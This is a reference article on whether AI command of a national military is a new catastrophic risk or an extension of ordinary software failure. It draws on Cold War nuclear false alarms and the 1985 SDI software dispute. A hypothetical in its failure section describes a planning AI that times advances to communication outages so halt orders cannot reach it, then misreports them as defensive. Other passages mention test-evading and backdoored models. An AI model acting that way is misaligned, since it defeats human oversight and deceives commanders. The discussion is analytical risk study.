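# AI Command of a National Military and Ordinary Software Failure as Catastrophic Risks

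## What the question means

Armed forces have relied on computers since the early Cold War to track aircraft, aim guns, plan supplies and warn of missiles. For most of that time, the programs followed rules that engineers wrote. Over the past decade, militaries have added machine learning systems, which learn their own ways of telling a tank from a truck, for example, by training on large amounts of data. AI command of a national military would go further, with software instead of officers deciding what a country's forces do.

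Writers disagree about what kind of danger AI command of a military would pose, and some think it is new. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on software that advises commanders, argues that the most advanced models could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects", partly because such a model may work towards something its operators never wanted. Sceptics reply that militaries have used unreliable software for decades and that AI extends the same unreliability to more weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues instead that the real risk comes from automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

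The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering and more tests will deal with a bug. They may do little about a system that behaves well in tests but differently in war, and they do nothing about an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen.

### From a head of government to a weapon

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct forces. Suppose a prime minister decides to destroy a bridge that an invading army needs. The defence minister sends the general commanding in that region a written order to destroy it, but not while refugees are crossing. The general's staff turn the order into a plan, choosing an aircraft, a bomb and an hour, and a military lawyer reads the plan. An air operations centre puts the mission on the next day's schedule. A squadron commander picks a crew, who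 fly to the river, check that the bridge matches the photograph, and release the bomb. Radar tracks, reports and satellite images then go back to the general, who learns from them whether the bridge is down. At every step somebody can ask for confirmation, notice the refugees, or refuse.

Nuclear forces have their own version of this chain. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) include the warning, communication and weapon systems, as well as the analysts, decision-makers and operators. They describe its two functions as carrying out nuclear strikes and preventing unauthorised ones.

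A guest in a podcast interview posted by Rodriguez attributes the many links in the military chain of command to the limits of the human mind. One commander cannot give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions. Software could coordinate far more units at once, which would make the middle of the chain seem unnecessary. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, a 2020 article, raises the concern that political leaders with such tools will bypass their staffs and their junior commanders. That matters here because people in the middle of the chain also catch mistakes.

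A government can hand over parts of this work to different degrees:

- **Advice.** A decision-support system analyses data and recommends options to a commander but does not itself order force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. When a target prepares to move, they ask for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the software notes that the available bomb has a wider blast.
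- **Human approval.** The system prepares a specific action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. The American Maven Smart System, which helps operators identify and strike targets, routes them through the chain of command for approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*.
- **Human supervision.** The system acts unless a person stops it. In work for the US military's research agency DARPA, Small Wars Journal reports, one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time; China then announced a figure of 200. Nobody can study 110 targets. Эксперт's *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a Russian overview, draws the consequence: the more drones an operator has, the more often he must leave the decision to the software on board.
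- **Full delegation.** The system decides and acts with no further human part. An autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, is full delegation on the scale of a single weapon.

A system is human-directed if a person gives the order to use force, as when software advises or a person must approve its proposals, no matter how much the software shaped the choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add that the software may already have made most of the decision by choosing which options the person sees.

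A description of AI command has to specify both how much is delegated to the system and the rank at which it operates. Maas and colleagues point out that weapons needing no guidance after launch date back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and they cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without a human operator. A homing torpedo acts with full delegation, but only against a single ship. A planning system that moved whole divisions subject to a general's veto would have less freedom but far greater reach.

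### Three sources of failure

Ordinary software failure is harm caused by a coding error, faulty data, a bad specification or a confusing interface in a program that pursues no aim of its own. For example, a programmer might mix up two grid zones in the code that converts map references for an artillery network, so that a battery shells a town south of a river instead of a depot north of it. The program makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so an engineer with the logs can find the faulty line and correct it.

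A navy might train a ship-recognition system on footage from the Persian Gulf and then use it in the Arctic, where ice on the rigging makes fishing boats look like missile craft. The system could report an attack flotilla even though every line of its code is correct. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that the main difference between learned systems and traditional software, which follows explicit rules, is that a learned system can produce outputs nobody predicted when conditions differ from those in its training data. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, had already described machine learning as both powerful and fragile. This kind of failure is harder to find than a bug because no one can detect it by reading the program. But the system isn't trying to cause harm, and a sceptic can fairly call the failure a more awkward kind of unreliability.

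The last case is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and operators did not intend. Suppose a general staff trains a planning system on thousands of war games and scores it by how much ground it holds. The government then puts it in charge of a border force during a truce. Orders to halt had always lowered its score in training, so it schedules its advances for the hours when the satellite link to the capital is down and no such order can reach it. It then reports the advances as defensive moves.

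Rosen and Anderson-Samways list milder forms. A system rewarded for a slightly wrong objective may come to select easily confirmed targets over important ones. Another may play down civilian casualties because its operators don't want to hear about them. Researchers have seen these types of failure in experiments with advanced models, but the military examples are the memo's extrapolation.

Misalignment often begins with something that looks like a bad specification, since in both cases somebody wrote down the wrong goal. But while a program with the wrong threshold only applies that threshold, a system that pursues a wrong goal can find new ways to reach it, including ways to get past the people who would stop it.

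### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accident meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The paper added a third category, structure, which covers the ways a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Those changes can lead to harm even when nobody misuses anything and every machine works as intended.

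By these definitions, the shelled town, the phantom flotilla and the broken truce are all accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's model case of an accident is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings, which is close to the Arctic example. The truce-breaking planner also behaves in a way nobody intended. Because the scheme puts software bugs and an AI commander's unintended decisions in the same category, it cannot settle whether AI command is a new kind of danger.

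Ordinary software failure excludes misuse, such as a leader ordering a massacre with software that works perfectly. Misuse also includes an enemy tampering with a model so that it passes its tests and then attacks allied troops, a possibility that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list.

Structure explains how faulty systems get into service. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would look bad while they were trying to impress a new chief executive. They also quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An army in that position might field the truce-breaking planner even if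 it knew the planner needed another year of trials.

Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse. One of them, Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

### When a failure is catastrophic

All of these failures could kill people, but few would be catastrophic in the sense used by researchers on global risk. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million or more deaths from a single event or a directly connected series, occurring within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. They acknowledge that any threshold is disputable. An earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković excluded events that kill 10,000 people, included those that kill 10 million, and left the range between undecided. Maas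 and colleagues then examine two ways in which military AI might reach their threshold.

One scenario is a drone swarm attack. Anthony Aguirre calculated that if a small lethal drone cost $100, half of them hit, and delivery doubled the cost, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. An attack causing a million casualties would then cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. The harder part is building two million working drones and getting them to their targets. Maas and colleagues doubted that this could happen soon, and cited a 2019 industry forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones over the next decade.

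That forecast has held up poorly. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so the argument that supply is scarce is weaker than it was in 2023. Their comparison of swarms with nuclear weapons has held up better. They quote Zachary Kallenborn's judgement that swarms could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, but would probably not match most larger nuclear weapons.

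Nuclear war is the other route, and Maas and colleagues think it far more likely to reach the threshold. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. They describe six scenarios in which AI makes such a war more likely:

- AI authorises launches or draws up target lists.
- AI speeds up a conflict until leaders decide in haste.
- AI fails in supporting systems, such as power grids or intelligence computers, on which nuclear forces depend.
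- AI-made disinformation misleads the people deciding.
- AI helps attackers break into nuclear command networks.
- AI lets one side track the other's submarines, so that striking first looks attractive.

Only the first of these hands nuclear decisions to a machine, and in 2023 few states seemed interested in doing so; some have since promised to keep humans in control. The rest involve escalation, an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. An AI system with no access to nuclear weapons could therefore still set off a catastrophe if it commanded conventional forces facing a nuclear power and blundered or attacked. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents built for cyberwar may be another route.

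### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

By early December 2026, no government had announced that AI commanded its armed forces. Militaries used AI mostly for advice, with humans approving strikes and individual weapons gaining autonomy. The public record is largely American.

Military use of AI for advice had become routine. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) gives a figure of 1.5 million users for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service. Scharre and Depp said in a 2026 interview that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, while nuclear uses were "taking a back seat". Human approval was under strain. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September said AI targeting might move too fast for the people meant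 to check it.

Some projects use AI in command itself, at the lowest levels. In October the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a news item from the Azerbaijani outlet Report, lists several of them. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Special Operations Command is building a system that lets air and sea drones from different makers coordinate on their own.

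KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the watchdog's mixed findings on oversight. Most of the ten teams had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines. But three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and the office that manages education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

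The new US Autonomous Warfare Command is a smaller step than it sounds. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. A human four-star officer would lead it, and it would supply drones and robots to the other forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. The Army's plans are more concrete. According to National Law Review, the systems the Army wants in the field by fiscal year 2028 include autonomous artillery and combat vehicles.

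American policy keeps responsibility with officers. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapons, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Rosen and Anderson-Samways had found that those rules covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but left out decision-support systems, which commanders were already using to choose targets. The technical barrier to giving AI more control has also fallen. According to an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, software can now run the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it, so keeping a person in the sequence has become a choice. Its example is cyber defence, where minutes count and a mistake may mean losing a network, but this is an easier test than moving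 an army.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The cases that follow range from Cold War warning computers to proposals for a force run by AI at every level. This reference compares them using the same five questions, which were written for this reference and do not come from the literature.

1. **How much force can one fault reach?** A jammed gun affects one crew. A fault can reach further through a common-mode failure, in which it disables or misdirects many units at once because they share a component, program or model. It can also strike a single point of failure, one element whose error or capture is enough to bring down or take over the whole system. If AI command differs from older software on this question alone, the sceptics are right: it is familiar unreliability with more weapons attached.
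2. **Can people intervene in time?** They need to notice the fault, understand it and have some working means of stopping it, all before the harm is done.
3. **Is the fault directed at a goal?** The grid-zone bug sends shells to the wrong place and takes no notice of attempts to correct it. The truce-breaking planner works around them. The claim of a new kind of danger rests mainly here.
4. **Would testing reveal it?** Testers find a bug if they try the right input, and a training gap if they think of the Arctic. A system that can tell a test from a war may pass every trial they devise.
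5. **What stands between the fault and harm?** It may be a second sensor, a suspicious officer, a locked weapon, or luck.

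## False alarms in nuclear warning computers

Computers had a part in decisions about nuclear war long before anyone proposed AI command. In the United States, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for aircraft and missiles, was responsible for warning of a nuclear attack. Its computers combined reports from radars and, from the 1970s, from satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors. NORAD sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues) put the warning time at about 15 minutes from the northern radars and perhaps 27 from satellites. A missile launched from a submarine off the coast left three to seven minutes.

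False alarms were routine. After a series of them in 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 3,703 conferences among duty officers in 18 months over events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. Officers held another 147, about two a week, to decide whether something might threaten North America. Four times, a threat still seemed possible, and a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

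Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects, and the other two began with NORAD's own equipment. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise produced a missile track that seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that this conference ended after five minutes, once the predicted impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka.

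### The rising Moon, 1960

The earliest of the famous false alarms occurred on 5 October 1960, days after the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating. The radar was more powerful than its designers had allowed for, and its pulses reached the rising Moon and returned 2.6 seconds later. An echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's 3,000-mile range would have taken about a thirtieth of a second. But the radar sent pulses continually, so the Moon's echo of an old pulse could look like a much nearer object's echo of a new one.

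At NORAD the alarm reached level five, the highest level at the time. The system should also have predicted where the missiles would land, but it made no predictions. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the staff treated the alarm as false for that reason. Wainstein and colleagues add that SAC did the same. The Moon crossed the radar's lower beam first and its upper beam 20 minutes later, by which time real missiles would have landed.

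Popular accounts are more dramatic than the two official ones. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on runways across the continent. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the radar reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, though he notes that accounts differ on whether anyone panicked. The official accounts mention neither the bombers nor the percentage. McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule later, says in his memoir *BMEWS* that NORAD closed the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, but in 1960 NORAD was still working in a building at an air base in Colorado Springs.

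In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) repeats another doubtful detail, that officers were reassured because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, but he draws a useful lesson from the case. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but such a proof does not check the model of the world on which the specification rests. The model at Thule included missiles but omitted the Moon, so even a flawless proof would not have prevented the alarm.

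Engineers fixed the problem by changing the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so that the receivers were on a different frequency by the time an echo returned from the Moon. Then vehicles driving near the radar caused false reports, and later satellites and pieces of satellites did too, and each source needed its own fix.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, a figure the National Security Archive gives from declassified records. The missiles were part of a test scenario that had got into NORAD's live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, reports that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something wrong within a minute. They also received data directly from some of the sensors, and the satellites and radars, which were working normally,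 showed no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had gone into action and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert.

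National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was using a simulated attack to test its new computers when the simulation passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. This corrects the newspapers, which blamed a member of staff for loading a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, which gives the same account. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not got the money.

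The most famous detail of the story is also the least certain. In a memoir by Robert Gates, later CIA director, the White House aide William Odom wakes national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Odom calls off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski would have phoned the president. The historian Stephen Schwartz, in a thread reposted as *On June 3, 1980, warning*, writes that Odom's notes from the time cast doubt on whether this call happened, and that Brzezinski may have conflated two alarms. Odom did receive one such call himself, when the Pentagon rang him at four in the morning on 3 October about the falling rocket body. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

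### A 46-cent chip, 1980

Brown told Carter that the November incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning. He may have been right about that fault, but seven months later a different one sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice in four days.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same layout as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that prepared them began turning some of the zeros into 2s. Brown's first memo to Carter on the subject, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records a six-second burst of these errors on 28 May, which showed 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen and ended before anyone had time to react.

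The next burst of false warnings lasted half an hour. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles because they got their data by another route. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, so the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first warning. After another six minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. A little later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

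According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, as procedure required, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first false display.

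NORAD kept running its live system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. The error recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

Brown's August memo, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), gives three causes: the circuit failed, the programs did too little to detect errors in outgoing messages, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Correcting any one of these beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner. Investigators still did not know why the circuit had failed, and the system contained 552 circuit boards of broadly similar design, so the remedies dealt with the consequences of a failure. NORAD got monitors on its outgoing lines and a line-check message that no longer contained a missile count. It also planned a stronger error check, in which the sender and receiver each calculate a code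 from the message and the receiver checks that the codes match. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

A hardware fault started the false alarm, but poor software and a bad message format let it reach the runway. The failure was of the familiar kind of unreliability.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 resembles the Moon alarm more than the two at NORAD. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, along the edge of the Earth, where the atmosphere would absorb most of the stray sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that one satellite lined up with the Sun and the Malmstrom missile base in Montana shortly after midnight in Moscow. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight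 into the satellite's infrared sensor, and the glare looked like missile exhaust. The computer reported five launches, one after another.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker where officers checked the satellites' warnings. He knew the system was new and might not work, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and then told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

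Radar was a limited check on the satellite warning because it could give only 15 minutes' notice, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov therefore had to rely on his own judgement more than the American officers did.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits Stanislav Petrov with averting nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, disagrees. The alarm went up the chain automatically, and officers at three or more levels of command above Petrov's would have assessed it. Soviet forces in 1983 expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig argues that the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the missiles, and that nobody would have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear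 command quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, believed instead that leaders with only a couple of minutes, told that an attack was under way, would have retaliated.

Podvig's view is more convincing, because the leaders in Blair's account would have heard of an attack only if the alarm had survived several more reviews, and by then the radars would have been providing useful information. But the evidence on Soviet procedure is thin. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had written that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear and called the incident "all but disastrous". Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves his praise, because it took courage to contradict a computer when the designers were proud that computers made the assessment.

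### How close the alarms came

People who worry about AI command often argue from these cases that ordinary faults nearly caused a nuclear war, and that people with independent evidence and some doubts about the machine prevented it. Without such people, they argue, the next bad chip might lead to a launch. There is better evidence that these people stopped the errors than that war was near.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from an attack on its base, and sending it to bomb the Soviet Union would have taken many further decisions by senior officers and civilians. Brown's secret memos support this view, which matters because public reassurance of this kind deserves some suspicion. He told Carter that he considered the computer problem "very serious" and that the department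 should be "brutally honest internally", but he still believed that the safeguards would stop any attack based on false information.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who treats the alarms as normal accidents, was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The June 1980 alarm partly tests this, because officers dismissed it within minutes even though the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier. But the superpowers were not in a confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962. The danger also depended on how the Soviet Union reacted. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good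 as America's.

The sample is also biased. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there would be no Senate report on it, so a list of survived alarms cannot show how often alarms end in war. The list can provide evidence about smaller failures that people would have survived and recorded, such as a false alarm that reached a missile attack conference. None had done so by 1980, which is evidence that the checks worked. That evidence is limited, because even if each of the 147 doubtful detections had had a 2 percent chance of getting that far, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none did over those 18 months. The count of 147 also leaves out false messages that the computers themselves produced. NORAD's spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

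### What stopped the errors

In three of the four cases, all except Petrov's, a routine check provided the decisive evidence, so the officers did not need the courage he showed. In the Moon case, the lack of impact predictions showed that the alarm was false. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared NORAD's display with data they received directly from the sensors. The designers had planned for such checks by using both satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects, because a single natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

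A program could have made the same comparison and held back the alarm until the two sources agreed. The independence of the second source mattered most. People could also notice things outside any rule, such as 220 missiles that had supposedly landed without a sound, and pick up a telephone. But they also made some things worse. SAC's officers alerted the bombers because their instructions told them to, and the Pacific Command's plane took off after the apparent threat had gone. Hart and Goldwater also worried about whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if it had arrived amid the false data.

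The comparison worked partly because these faults were accidental, so nothing coordinated the errors across channels. The faulty circuit inserted 2s into one stream of messages, did not affect the satellite data, and sent different numbers to different command posts. A misaligned system with access to several channels could make them agree. The false alarms are therefore good evidence that independent sensors catch accidents, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a system trying to deceive its operators.

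### An AI in Petrov's place

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." It might not have been able to question whether a new satellite was reliable or why the United States would fire only five missiles, and it would not have known the stakes. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this describes software with fixed rules. Language models have plenty of context about nuclear strategy, and developers can train them to be cautious in a flexible way.

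Rodriguez is right about the knowledge, since a current model could produce all of Petrov's reasons. It is harder to know whether the model would act on them. Petrov's main reason was also a guess about American strategy, which would be more dangerous as a policy, because an enemy who learned that a model reliably dismissed five-missile attacks could launch one. If a government put the same model in every command post, a fault in the model would be a common-mode failure, and the posts might no longer produce the kind of disagreement that helped expose the false data in June 1980.

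The case for AI is stronger at an earlier stage, the analysis of sensor data. Scharre himself thinks it could give leaders more reliable information and more time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways to reduce false alarms. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a broken sensor from its odd readings.

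Tools like these would have helped in some of the four cases. A filter for speed and altitude should have rejected the Moon, since according to McManus its apparent movements did not match a real missile's. Fault detection would have helped in June 1980, although an ordinary error-detecting code can catch many such faults without AI. The 1979 test scenario entered the system after the sensors, so better analysis of satellite data would have helped only if somebody compared that data with the display, which the officers did anyway. The 1983 alarm is the hardest case because the glare looked like a missile's exhaust, and in the system's first autumn of service engineers would have had few examples of such reflections to train a program on. The Soviet Union apparently solved the problem by adding a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a different angle.

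Any filter must also avoid throwing out a real launch. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between sensitivity and false alarms a continuing problem, and AI could improve that balance without removing the need for one. Brown worried that crews who had seen too many false alarms might ignore a real one, and fewer false alarms would ease that worry. But they would also give crews less practice in doubting their screens, and Agahi warns against excessive reliance on automated assessments. Crews who evaluated two possible attacks a week had that practice constantly, while an officer whose system raised one false alarm in ten years would have almost none.

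## The 1985 dispute over missile-defence software

Cold War warning computers reported attacks, and people decided how to respond. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile-defence system that would also have to fight. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to work out how. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, would put sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground. Software would coordinate them, which planners called battle management.

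Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that this software would have to detect an attack, work out where the missiles came from and where they were going, and tell warheads from decoys. It would then have to assign each target to a weapon, control the weapon, and check whether the shot had worked.

A missile-defence system would have had very little time to respond. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, a report by a Pentagon advisory panel, explains that missiles are easiest to find while their engines burn, which takes only a few minutes. Each missile then releases about ten warheads on separate paths, perhaps with decoys among them. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and their final fall through the atmosphere may last only 40 seconds. Adams, in the 1990 thesis *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software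 Debates*, estimates that the system would have to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys.

People would have had a small part in the battle. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the project in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which said that a human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire and could shut it down. But nobody could have approved its targets one by one.

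### Parnas's argument

David Parnas was a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. He joined the panel that became the Eastport group, and resigned on 28 June 1985 with eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust SDI's software. He wrote that he had no objection to weapons work and that his reasons were technical.

He started with a problem that affects all software. Most engineering deals with quantities that vary smoothly, so a small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends. If the bridge holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, it will hold eleven. Engineers cannot make the same inference about software, because a program that tracks 999 targets perfectly may fail at 1,000 if somebody left room for only three digits. Testers also cannot try every case, because a large program has far too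 many possible states. Computer chips have many states too, but they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, and engineers can test one such circuit completely. Software has little repetition, so testers cannot rely on this method.

Society gets by with unreliable software because programmers work by trial and error. Companies release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy managers, and users then find more. The rest of Parnas's argument is about why SDI could not have improved this way.

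The software's designers could not know in advance what attack it would face. Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, such as how often to measure their position and which signals to ignore as noise. The Soviet Union could make those assumptions wrong by changing its missiles and decoys, even on the day of the attack. It could also destroy part of the computer network. Engineers had built programs that coped with broken equipment, but in Parnas's experience these worked only when failures were rare, independent of each other and predictable from past failures. The system also needed spare capacity and had to be able to miss a deadline without lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold for a network under attack.

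Nobody could test the SDI system under realistic conditions, because that would have required a nuclear war. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required tests on the ground and then in the air, and errors still appeared in combat.

Software became reliable through corrections made while it was in use, but a missile attack would be over before a programmer could make any. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make such corrections, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

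The calculations also had hard deadlines, since a correct aiming point is useless once the missile has passed. Programmers usually plan for the heaviest load a system will face, but for SDI they could not estimate it, because the enemy would decide how many objects to launch and how many computers to destroy. To show the effect of an unusual load, Adams cites the American military's worldwide command network, which carried messages well enough in routine use but slowed badly during an exercise once more regional centres joined it.

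Finally, most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, which different teams would modify independently for years. Each change could disrupt another part that relied on the old behaviour.

Software's lack of continuity affects a payroll program as much as a missile defence. Many large systems, such as air traffic control, also have deadlines and changing parts, though SDI would have had them in an extreme form. Any weapon may meet an enemy who does something new. But SDI would have had to work in its first battle, with no realistic test beforehand and no chance of repair during it. Most of the argument depends on these last two premises, because without them engineers could have found the errors in the usual way.

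### Why Parnas expected no help from AI

Some of SDI's supporters hoped that artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Parnas replied that the term had two senses. The first was any use of computers for problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this sort, but each success came from careful study of one problem, and he could find no general technique to borrow.

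The term also meant a specific way of programming, in which developers asked human experts for their rules of thumb and wrote them into a program. Parnas called this approach dangerous. The rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and developers added another whenever the program failed on a case. The result was usually a program whose behaviour nobody could predict. He had read that the standard success story, a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, had become a nightmare to maintain. Some of SDI's tasks had no experts to ask. Parnas doubted, for example, that anybody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

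He was no more hopeful about "automatic programming", in which a person specifies what a program should do and a computer writes it. In the 1940s the phrase referred to software that punched the right holes in a paper tape, and later to languages such as FORTRAN. Each advance reduced the detail programmers had to write, but they still had to specify what they wanted, and they made mistakes in doing so.

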